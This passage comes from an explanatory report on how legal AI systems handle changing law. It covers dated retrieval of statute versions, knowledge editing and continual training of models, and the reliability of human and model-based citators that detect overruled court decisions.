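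Following the retrieved text is the better policy whenever the text is right more often than the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1. If documents are right with probability π, always following them scores 2π − 1 on average. In the German test, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40 percent of outcomes on recent amendments right from memory. If the rest count as wrong, relying on memory scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so following the documents is better if more than 40 percent of them are right. A well-kept statute database easily meets that threshold, but the open web may not, especially for older law. Pham Van and Tran argue more generally that no fixed rule for choosing between text and memory suits every source.

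Removing the wrong version of a statute is safer than giving the model both versions and relying on it to choose. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on stored facts that had later been updated. Given the full record, the model correctly answered all 26 questions that had no older conflicting value, but only 11 of the 74 that did. The updates were invented and may also have contradicted the model's training, which would make the test unusually hard. But *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, HoH, in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the search had also found the current ones.

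The model should also receive the validity period of each text. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different question dates, one before and one after the guidance changed. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also said when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A label such as "in force until 31 December 2024" is therefore much more useful than the page's publication date.

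### Where dated retrieval goes wrong

If the software extracts the wrong date, the filter can exclude the governing version from the search, and improving the search will not recover it. In the auditor's case, a program that used the date of the loss instead of the date of the audit opinion could retrieve the higher liability cap, and its answer would still cite a real version with a correct validity period. The German test was easier in this respect because every question included a suitable date. Real users often give several dates or none. If there is no date, the system can ask for one, or assume today's date and say so in the answer.

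An index (the searchable copy of the database) may also lack a recent amendment. The old version then has no end date, so the filter treats it as current. Some operators have a second model check the answer, but this is a weak safeguard if that model relies on the same records.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested such checks in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using internet standards, which replace one another much as statutes do. The checking model received dated summaries of an old standard and its replacement, and had to notice that an answer cited the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 errors from the summaries alone. With an added record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for these three models, but they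 also raised more false alarms about standards that had only been amended. An operator would do better to compare the index regularly with the official gazette and show users the date of the last update.

Web pages often have no reliable date, so filtering them by date is guesswork. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them, and set it to favour newer documents. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of answers spoiled by outdated text by 5 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated text to the top.

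Rerankers can also favour recent text when the query doesn't call for it. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added made-up publication dates to passages without changing the wording. Rerankers based on language models moved the passages with later dates up the ranking. For a question about the law of 2017, this bias favours later versions over the one that applied then. It does much less harm if the reranker runs only after the date filter has removed the superseding version.

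A court can change a statute's meaning by reinterpreting it, even when its text and validity period stay the same. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a system that retrieves past law must record when a reinterpretation took effect and for whom. None of the statute databases in these tests records this information.

Finally, the model may not search at all. In the German study, ChatGPT and Claude could search the web but did not have to. Prior and colleagues do not report how often they searched, so ChatGPT-5.1's gain of only seven points on recent amendments could reflect poor results, unread results or a failure to search. A model may skip the search when its training strongly favors an answer that used to be right. Operators can prevent this by running retrieval automatically for every legal question, as both dated systems in that study did.

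## Updating the model itself by editing or further training

Dated retrieval doesn't change the model itself. That is enough when someone asks a legal question and the software treats it as one. But when a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a lease, the request doesn't mention section 574b, so probably nothing triggers a search for it. The model may then follow the old rule and add a clause telling the tenant to object by signed letter. Some products have no retrieval at all, so the model's parameters are their only source.

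Developers have three options for changing a model's parameters. Knowledge editing changes a few of them to alter the model's output about one fact. In continual training, the developer trains the existing model further on newer text. In full retraining, the developer trains a new model from the start.

### Writing a fact into one layer

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Newer methods have surpassed it, but many build on it, and its formula shows clearly what an edit does.

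A language model processes text in layers and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer contains two matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The first matrix helps produce a key k, which represents a subject such as "the Space Needle". W turns k into a value Wk, which carries information such as "is in Seattle".

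To find out where a model recalls a fact, they added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the fact, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, middle layers mattered a great deal at the last token of the name. (Where a fact appears to sit may be a poor guide to where to edit it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis, cites earlier work that found no correlation between the two.)

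ROME replaces W in one of these layers with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key of the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- v\* is the new value, which the software finds by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer.
- C summarises the keys that the layer usually handles, estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
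- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, so the added term is a column times a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for that subject. Every other key k gets a share of the change too:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The share s is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for most unrelated subjects. If s were 0.6 for a neighbouring section of the same statute, that section's value would move by 60 percent of the change made to the edited subject.

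Suppose an operator edits a model to say that the tenant's right to see the receipts behind a bill for running costs is in section 556(4) of the Civil Code, where the 2024 act put it. The model should then answer correctly when asked where that right is, but it would probably still recite the old paragraph 4 when asked what section 556(4) says, because ROME's edits work in one direction only. Covering both directions takes two edits, and the old paragraph's move to 556(5) takes another two, so this one renumbering needs at least four.

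An edit can also cause a model to generate new false statements. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's output credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### Testing an edit

Researchers usually check four things. The table applies them to the earlier example of a legislature that raises the threshold for theft from 1,000 to 3,000 yuan.

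| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At what value does theft become a crime? | 3,000 yuan |
| Paraphrase | How much must someone steal before a court can convict them of theft? | 3,000 yuan |
| Untouched neighbours | At what value does fraud become a crime? | whatever it was before |
| Consequences | Someone stole 2,000 yuan yesterday. Is that a crime? | no |

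On invented facts, ROME scored 100 percent for success, 96 percent for paraphrases and 75 percent for neighbours, compared with 78 percent for neighbours in the unedited model. Ordinary training on the single new fact also scored 100 percent for success, but only 40 percent for neighbours. These scores are generous, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

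*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that later tests also had flaws. Many used teacher forcing, in which the software feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. Suppose the right answer is "three thousand yuan" and the edited model begins with "one". The software marks that word wrong, replaces it with "three" and asks for the next word. The model continues with "thousand yuan" and scores two out of three, although a real user would have read "one thousand yuan".

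Yang and colleagues instead let the edited models answer freely. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate of six methods was 38.5 percent, compared with the roughly 96 percent reported in earlier work. Rates ranged from 1 percent for a method called GRACE to 59 percent for ROME and 61 percent for a simple form of fine-tuning (further training on a small, targeted set of examples). All these figures are for one edit at a time, and after 1,000 edits in a row, the average fell to about 10 percent.

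### Rewriting 180 Chinese articles

Legal provisions are much longer than the answers in most editing tests. For *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), annotators from law schools altered 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. For each article, they wrote a case question whose answer changes with the alteration. The researchers then tried to update four Chinese models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of them, Baichuan2-13B-Chat.

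| Method | Recites the new text | Names the article, given its text | Knows what changed | Applies it to a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1 | 51 | 55 | 42 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 32 | 99 | 67 | 64 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 7 | 87 | 58 | 45 |
| Full fine-tuning | 77 | 41 | 58 | 44 |
| Self-Edit | 100 | 1 | 56 | 47 |
| ROME | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about each new article and then trains the model on them. After this training, Baichuan2 recited all 180 articles perfectly but applied them to cases only slightly better than before. It also almost stopped naming articles when asked to, so the training had damaged its ability to follow instructions. The annotators changed the articles' wording but not their numbers, which helps explain the 51 percent without any update.

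ROME ruined Baichuan2 and two of the other models. The damage grew with the number of edits. When Wang and colleagues edited a fresh copy of Baichuan2 for each of the nine chapters, the model still answered 36 percent of the case questions correctly. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for a single short fact and warned that it was not practical for large updates, so Wang and colleagues' test was a harsh one. *AnyEdit* (2025) tries to overcome the limit on length by splitting a long text into chunks and editing them in one after another.

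All four models are small and old by current standards. Even when given the correct article, the other three got at most half of the case questions right. The exact scores matter little now, but the gap between reciting a new provision and applying it suggests that a test of recitation alone may not show whether a model can apply the law.

### Thousands of edits

The German gazette publishes just over one item a day. If the average item changed five provisions, an operator would have to make about 2,000 edits a year, not counting the extra edits needed to make each change in both directions.

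Current editing methods can fail when edits are made one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B this way. Two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, broke down after 2,000, and the model also lost general language ability. Making all 10,000 edits in one batch still worked. Repeated amendments to one statute may be harder still. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies several edits to the same subject, the paper's own method scored 67 percent on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59 percent after 40.

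Liu and colleagues proved that sequential editing can match a batch exactly. Their update simplifies to

W_new = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the key and value of the new fact, λ sets the weight of the edits, and A is a running total built from the keys of every edit so far and of the knowledge to preserve. In methods that ignore earlier edits, the bound on how far the parameters can drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. With this update it does not grow, although rounding errors can still accumulate.

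The formula finds the parameters that best fit all the edits made so far, which causes a problem if a legislature changes the same threshold twice. The two edits have nearly the same key but different values, so the best fit lies between the two values. The operator would have to remove the superseded edit before adding the new one.

Some researchers have moved away from changing the model's parameters. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves the edits relevant to each question, which makes it similar to ordinary retrieval.

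### From the edited fact to its consequences

Lawyers rarely need just one fact. For example, to tell a tenant whether the objection needs a handwritten signature, a model has to combine section 574b, which requires text form, with section 126b, which defines text form without requiring such a signature. Researchers who study model editing call this a two-hop question.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why ROME does badly here. A model may need the new fact in an early layer to look up the next one, so an edit in a later layer comes too late. The edited model also tends to give the new fact as its answer whatever the question. Writing the same fact into the model more than once raised accuracy by at least 15.5 percentage points. That was a 96 percent increase, which implies that accuracy rose only from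 about 16 to about 32 percent. The model's other answers also got somewhat worse.

The problem may be larger when legislatures change a definition, as they often do. The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which editing a concept's definition worked reliably but had little effect on concrete examples. After such an edit, a model could reproduce the new definition of text form and still give a tenant the outdated answer that an email is void.

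Tests of such reasoning can also overstate how well the methods work. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found 1,852 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K, a commonly used set of multi-step questions, where an edited fact was itself the final answer. A model could get those right just by repeating the edit.

### Continual training and forgetting

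In continual training, the model trains on new statutes and judgments as they appear, so no one has to break the law into single facts. The main danger is forgetting, because the same parameters hold old and new material, and training on the new changes them regardless of the effect on the old.

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) tested this on six tasks, such as assigning topics to British and EU legislation and predicting which human rights a state had violated. The researchers first trained small models on either the older or the newer half of the data. In the task of assigning 21 topics to EU legislation, models trained on the older half scored 59 out of 100 on later documents, and models trained on the newer half scored 64. Training on both halves raised the score to 68, so the older text still helped.

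They then trained the models on one period at a time, in order. This helped on three of the six tasks and hurt on the other three, where the models adapted too closely to the latest period. Three common remedies limit the damage:

- Replay mixes some older documents into each round of training.
- A penalty discourages changes to parameters that mattered earlier. The training software minimises the loss on new text plus λΣFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)², where Fᵢ estimates how important parameter θᵢ was for the earlier text.
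- Added modules leave the original parameters frozen and train only a small number of new ones.

Over many successive test periods, these remedies beat both ordinary training and plain chronological training in nearly every comparison, usually by no more than a few points.

But Santosh and colleagues tested the models only on documents from after the training period, so a model could have forgotten all the earlier law without scoring lower. They argued that "the practical need for performance over past data is limited", which is reasonable for a service that sorts new legislation by topic but wrong for legal advice.

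Ovcharov did test older cases. A model trained on Ukrainian rulings in chronological order gained 16.5 points on rulings from 2022 onwards and 6.2 points on those from before 2014. When trained in reverse order, it lost 14.3 points on the newest rulings. The gain on older rulings is weak evidence that chronological training preserves old law, because a model trained only on rulings since 2022 scored 69.3 on the oldest cases, slightly more than the 67.2 of a model trained on rulings from that period. Predicting those outcomes evidently took little knowledge of the earlier law. The results also rest on one or two training runs each, and a simple keyword method beat all the neural models.

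### Adding modules as the law shifts

*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) extends the idea of added modules. The system keeps a base model, GPT-2 medium, frozen and trains one small module on judgments in date order. When new text becomes unusually hard to predict compared with recent text, the system treats this as a sign that legal language has shifted. It then freezes the current module and continues training on a copy of it.

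For each input, the software then decides how much to use each module. It groups the texts on which each module trained into clusters and measures the distance dᵢ from the input to module i's nearest cluster. Module i gets the weight

wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dⱼ)

With three modules at distances 2, 4 and 4, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The software averages the modules' parameters with these weights and uses the result to generate an answer.

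Santosh and Vuong used 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 of the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity, which reflects a model's average uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 2.5 is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Human rights judgments | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 3.22 | 5.28 |
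| One added module | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |
| Best replay method | 2.45 | 4.63 |

LexTempus practically matches the best replay method while training only 0.8 percent as many parameters and storing no old documents. Most of its gain over ordinary training comes from having any module, since choosing modules by similarity rather than favouring recent ones improved perplexity by only 0.02. When the models had to write the next paragraph of newer human rights judgments, replay did better, scoring 70 for factual consistency against 65 for LexTempus.

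In one example, the models wrote reasoning for a case about the legal recognition of a transgender man's gender. The replay model relied on *Cossey* (1990). LexTempus relied on *Christine Goodwin* (2002), in which the court abandoned the position it had taken in *Cossey*. Santosh and Vuong argue that replay mixes old and new precedents without regard to their order. This is plausible, but they give only two examples, and the second is weaker because the newer decision did not overturn the older one.

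The modules also have no dates attached. The software compares the wording of a question with earlier texts, so a question in present-day language about the law of 1995 could draw mainly on the newest module.

### Why overwriting old law is an error

An edit that replaces the old rule with the new one corrects outdated answers but creates errors about earlier events. If an operator edits the model to say that section 323 caps an auditor's liability at €1.5 million, the model will probably get the March 2020 audit case wrong, even if it answered correctly before the edit.

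ROME makes this especially likely because it averages the key over many contexts to make the edit work in all of them. The edit therefore tends to apply even when a question begins "In March 2020". In effect, a successful edit builds in newer-law bias. The four standard tests don't reveal this, because none covers facts from before the change. An edit of a legal rule needs a fifth test, such as whether the model still gives €1 million as the auditor's cap for 2020.

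Continual training can have the same effect, depending on the training text. LeKUBE's fine-tuning examples paired an article's number with its new wording and gave no date, which teaches a model that the article has only ever had one version. Training on both versions with their validity periods would be better, such as "in writing until 31 December 2024, in text form since 1 January 2025". Wang and colleagues call choosing between old and new law a main challenge in updating legal models, but their benchmark tests only whether a model can tell what changed.

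### Cost, delay and control

Editing takes little compute for a handful of facts, but it can take more than fine-tuning when there are many. For LeKUBE's 180 articles, ROME took 57 minutes on four graphics processors. Full fine-tuning took 30 minutes on two, and training only a few added parameters took 15 minutes.

| | Editing | Continual training | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | low for a few facts | low for small updates, higher for a large body of law | by far the highest |
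| Delay | minutes or hours, plus testing | hours or longer, plus testing | until the developer's next model |
| Auditability | a log can list every edit, but not its side effects | a log can list the training texts, but not what each one changed | the same, with far more text |
| Reversibility | subtract the change | remove an added module, or restore a saved copy | go back to the previous model |

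Testing an updated model may take more work than updating it, because changing the parameters could affect any answer. The operator therefore has to check even answers unrelated to the legal change. By contrast, changing a provision in a statute database affects only the answers that use that provision.

ROME's edits are easier to audit than most changes to a model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that an auditor can identify the edited layer from the pattern the rank-one change leaves in the parameters, even without a log. An operator who has kept the added matrix can undo the edit by subtracting it. This is less safe after many edits, because the software calculated each later edit for a model that already contained the earlier ones.

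Editing also requires direct access to the model's parameters. An operator who uses a closed model over the internet normally lacks this access and has to wait for the developer to release an update. Until then, the operator can correct the model only through the text they give it.

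## Checking whether a court decision is still good law

Dated retrieval works for statutes because every version has a validity period. A court decision has no end date, and only a later opinion shows that a court has overruled it.

In 1807 Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Maine, based an argument on an English decision without knowing that a court had overturned it. According to the State Bar of Michigan, the experience led him to compile *Overruled Cases*, a list of decisions that had lost their force. Lawyers now check for this with citators, services that record how later decisions have treated an earlier one. The two main American citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite.

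### From a later citation to a warning

A citator has to do five things for each decision:

1. Find every later decision that cites it.
2. Classify what each later court did to it, for example followed, criticised or overruled it.
3. Work out whether that court had the authority to do so.
4. Trace what happened to the decision itself on appeal.
5. Combine the results into a signal, usually a coloured symbol with a short phrase.

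Even the first step, finding the citations, is hard because courts refer to the same case in different ways. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, by Gao of the Free Law Project, explains that a court may cite *Miranda v. Arizona* in full once and then write "the Miranda case" or just "id., at 508". The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind the CourtListener database, has written a program called Eyecite to find all these forms.

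In the second step, it matters who is writing. A precedent is not overruled just because a dissenting judge complains that the majority has in effect overruled it.

The third step depends on the court hierarchy. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) sets out the American rules. On federal law, a trial court must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for its own region, while decisions from other regions can only persuade it. If a federal trial court in Texas says that a decision by the appeals court for California's region is wrong, the appeals court's decision still binds federal trial courts in California.

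Shepard's uses red for a case that is no longer good law, orange for questioned validity, yellow for possible negative treatment, green for positive treatment and blue for analysis. KeyCite's red and yellow flags have roughly the same meanings as the red and yellow Shepard's signals.

### What can happen to a decision

The labels behind the colours differ a great deal in their consequences.

| Treatment | What happened | Can a lawyer still rely on the decision? |
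|---|---|---|
| Reversed | a higher court overturned the result in the same case | not on the points reversed |
| Vacated | a court wiped out the judgment, often so that a lower court could decide again | not as binding precedent |
| Overruled | a court with authority over it rejected its legal rule in a later case | not for that rule |
| Superseded by statute | the legislature changed the rule it applied | only where the old rule still governs |
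| Limited | a later court narrowed its rule to certain situations | yes, in those situations |
| Criticised | a later court called it wrong but left it standing | yes, but the other side will cite the criticism |
| Distinguished | a later court found its own facts too different for the rule to apply | yes |

A decision that a statute has superseded can still govern older facts. In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an 1866 civil rights law covered racial discrimination in making a contract but not harassment on the job. Congress rejected that reading in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but the Court held in *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994) that *Patterson* still governed conduct before the act. A lawyer with a case about such conduct who discarded *Patterson* because of a citator's red flag would have applied the wrong law.

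A court can also overrule one point in a decision and leave the rest. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court barred two kinds of evidence when a jury decides on a death sentence: evidence about the victim and the murder's effect on the family, and the family's opinions about the crime, the defendant and the right sentence. Four years later, in *Payne v. Tennessee*, the Court overruled the ban on the first kind. It left the ban on the family's opinions in place because the *Payne* trial had involved no such opinions.

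Oklahoma's highest criminal court nevertheless upheld a death sentence that three relatives of the victims had recommended to the jury, after deciding that *Payne* had implicitly overruled all of *Booth*. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016) because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents. Until it did so, *Booth*'s ban on such recommendations remained binding.

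A red flag on *Booth* is therefore correct for one of its holdings and wrong for the other. The study site Fiveable warns students that a red flag may not apply to every holding in a case, and tells them to read the later case.

### How accurate the established citators are

Lawyers have a duty to check these signals and tend to trust them. The best-known test, by the law librarian Paul Hellyer in 2018, suggests they should be more cautious. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, Hellyer started from 73 decisions that one federal appeals court published in January 1984. He collected 357 pairs of an earlier decision and a later one citing it, where at least one of the three citators had marked the relationship as negative. He then read the later opinions himself.

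Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two thirds. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15 percent. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, notes that the serious errors were mostly in the editors' analysis. The citations the citators missed altogether were mainly in unpublished opinions, which usually matter less. But each citator mislabelled at least one of the four relationships in which the Supreme Court had overruled a case, and one citator got three of them wrong.

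The 15 percent figure makes the citators look more inconsistent than they are, because the sample leaves out every relationship that all three classed as harmless. It therefore also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed, so the error rates may be too low. All the earlier decisions come from one court in one month, and the services may have improved since 2018.

Kirschenfeld's smaller study found that Shepard's labels were somewhat more accurate than KeyCite's. An earlier version of the study won a student prize with LexisNexis in its name, and LexisNexis owns Shepard's, so independent confirmation would be useful.

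Newer comparisons come mostly from vendors. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) searched for cases on the admissibility of evidence and compared the signals on the first 1,000 that both services held. Shepard's had a red signal on 2.6 percent and KeyCite on 2.4 percent, and the company concluded that the two identify bad law at nearly identical rates. But the study only counted the signals, without checking whether they were correct or whether KeyCite's 24 red signals were on the same cases as Shepard's 26.

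### Misses and false alarms

Recall and precision measure a citator's errors. Recall is the share of overruled cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose a brief cites 100 cases, and courts have overruled 10 of them. Program A flags 15 cases, including 9 of the overruled ones, so its recall is 90 percent (9/10) and its precision is 60 percent (9/15). Program B flags 6, all correctly, so its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 100 percent. B is more accurate overall because it makes four mistakes and A makes seven.

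Most lawyers should still prefer A. A lawyer who checks a wrong flag loses perhaps fifteen minutes reading the later opinion and finding that the case is fine. If a flag is missing, nothing prompts the lawyer to look, and the overruled case may go into the brief.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of models that choose which case to cite, measures errors in a way that reflects this:

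cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

Here k is the number of needless reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. If k is 10, A's total penalty is 10 + 6 = 16 and B's is 40. A is better whenever k is above 2. Demir uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrative values and knows of no measured value for legal research.

The same reasoning shows when a program should flag a case. If p is the probability that the case is no longer good law, the expected harm is pk if the program leaves it unflagged and 1 − p if the program flags it. Flagging does less expected harm when p is greater than 1/(1 + k), which is only about 9 percent if k is 10.

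This has a limit, because people who see too many false alarms stop opening alerts. In the LexisNexis comparison, both citators put yellow signals on more than a fifth of the cases.

### Language models as citators

Employing lawyers to read thousands of new opinions a day is expensive, and the Free Law Project wants to build a free citator with language models instead. Its May 2025 pilot used about 1,000 records, drawn from 149 opinions that the Supreme Court had overruled and others that it had not. The project gave each model six sentences on either side of a citation to classify whether the later opinion overruled the earlier one.

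Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90 percent. Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is weighted toward the lower of the two, was above 80 percent. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80 percent. These results imply that Claude's precision was between about 67 and 80 percent.

Precision would be lower in ordinary use. The pilot had 15 overruled opinions for every 100 others, a ratio Gao calls realistic, but fewer than 3 percent of cases in the LexisNexis comparison had red signals. If Claude caught 90 percent of the pilot's overruled opinions and 75 percent of its flags were right, it would have made about 134 correct flags and 45 false ones, wrongly flagging about 5 percent of the sound opinions. In 1,000 cases with only 26 overruled, the same error rates would produce 23 correct flags and 51 false ones, and precision would fall to 31 percent.

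The project has since worked on a larger test set. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that by September 2025, thirty volunteer experts had reviewed more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court cases, and nearly 4,000 of those citations had a final label. Two people read each case, and a third resolves any disagreement. The labeling scheme has one category for citations on which the experts cannot agree and another for those where the model lacks good evidence for its prediction.

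Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* to launch the citator in 2026. In November 2026, the organisation was looking for people to help launch what Reitman, in *Volunteers Needed*, called an "ambitious new resource". Reitman did not name the resource.

Demir and Canbaz asked models to make finer distinctions. They took Hellyer's relationships, removed those that experts might reasonably disagree about, and kept the 239 for which CourtListener had the later opinion. The models classified each relationship using either 16 labels or five broader groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the groups, getting 79.1 percent correct. It found 21 of the 30 decisions that a court had invalidated and wrongly classified four others as invalidated.

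Some of Gemini's errors were debatable. When one court declined to follow a precedent because of its "unintended and inequitable results", Gemini classified this as criticism, while the answer key classified it as "not followed". Other errors were plain mistakes. In one case, the court corrected a party's exaggerated reading of a precedent, and Gemini treated this as the court narrowing the precedent itself.

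Demir and Canbaz also ranked the five groups by severity, from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case, with "limited or distinguished" at 3. A model's error is the difference between the rank of its answer and the rank of the correct one, so calling an overruled case neutral is an error of 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, 0.39.

This scale improves on plain accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. It gives the same 4-point penalty for calling a neutral case overruled, although that mistake does much less harm. It also favors answers in the middle of the scale. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would be right 65 percent of the time and would have an average error between 0.42 and 0.51, based on the published label counts. Five of the eight combinations of model and prompt scored worse than that, even though such a program would miss all 30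 invalidated decisions.

Zhang and colleagues gave models whole opinions instead of excerpts. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court decisions in which a majority in the later case had expressly overruled the earlier one. Half of the later opinions were longer than 17,600 words. The models had to name the overruled case, then confirm a real overruling, then reject the false claim that the older case had overruled the newer one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

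| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |

Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns of failure. The models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82 percent of pairs since 1954 but in only 6 of the 17 from before 1882. The models also seemed to rely on shallow clues, since they could reject an impossible overruling by comparing two years but often couldn't confirm a real one from the text. On the open question, their answers were sometimes chronologically impossible, such as one in which a 1914 decision overruled a 1925 case. Other answers were incomplete, such as one that named another case that *Payne* overruled but left out *Booth*.

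The perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence that the models understand anything, even dates, because a model that always answered no would get them too. Every pair was also a real overruling, so the study measures how often a model misses an overruling but not how often it would wrongly label a valid case as overruled.

A citator might do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 looks much better at confirming overrulings. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 overrulings and answered "unknown" 3 times, while Gemini wrongly denied about 5 and answered "unknown" 131 times. If a person reviews every "unknown" and a missed overruling is k times as bad as a review, Demir's formula gives 55k + 3 for GPT-5 and 5k + 131 for Gemini, so Gemini does better when k is more than about 2.6.

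All three tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. Swidey's procedure for counting dead citations already detected nearly all of the famous overrulings he tried it on.

### Overruling without saying so

Courts do not always say when they are overruling a decision. A higher court may adopt a rule that contradicts a lower court's older decision without mentioning that decision. Judges on the federal appeals court for the western states may then treat their own court's precedent as overruled if it is clearly irreconcilable with the new rule. The rule for Supreme Court precedents is stricter. In 1989 the Court told lower courts to keep following any of its decisions that directly controls a case, even if later rulings have undermined that decision's reasoning. The Oklahoma court broke this rule when it declared that the rest of *Booth* was no longer good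 law.

A citator that starts from citations cannot find an overruling in an opinion that doesn't cite the older case. Tests of AI models provide little evidence on this problem, because Zhang and colleagues left out implicit overrulings and Demir and Canbaz's data include only one. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) studies a similar problem in French law, where a court may apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it, so a keyword search misses the decision.

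One alternative is to compare the rules that cases state. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used a model to turn summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases into short statements of law. Software picked out about 199,000 pairs of statements with similar wording, and a second model judged 1,946 of the pairs to be contradictory. The study then used the dates of the cases and the outcome of the newer one to decide whether it had overruled the older one.

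This could find conflicts that don't show up in citations, but it is too unreliable to settle whether a decision has been overruled. Human reviewers accepted only 44 of 59 supposedly overruled statements (about 75 percent), compared with about 90 percent of the others. The check on outcomes is also weak, because "reversed" in those records refers to the judgment under appeal, and the Supreme Court can reverse a lower court without changing any of its own precedents. The method also cannot detect when Congress has superseded a case.

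Software also cannot simply mark as bad law every decision that relied on an overruled one. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* were still precedent. When a later decision may have implicitly overruled an earlier one, a citator would do better to show the lawyer both and let the lawyer judge whether the earlier one is still good law.

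### What AI research tools do with the signals

Many citation-checking programs do not check whether a case has been overruled. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test from 1,300 excerpts with five kinds of error: cases that don't exist, names that don't match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. A brief that accurately quoted the overruled part of *Booth*, with the correct page number, would contain none of these errors. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, but only 41 percent of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8 found 63 percent, and 76 percent of its flags were right.

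Part of the difficulty is access to data. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. The Free Law Project now connects CourtListener to AI agents. *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (Free Law Project, 2026) lists court opinions and citation networks among the things an agent can use. A citation network shows which cases cite *Booth* but not how they treated it, so the agent would have to read those cases and classify the treatment itself.

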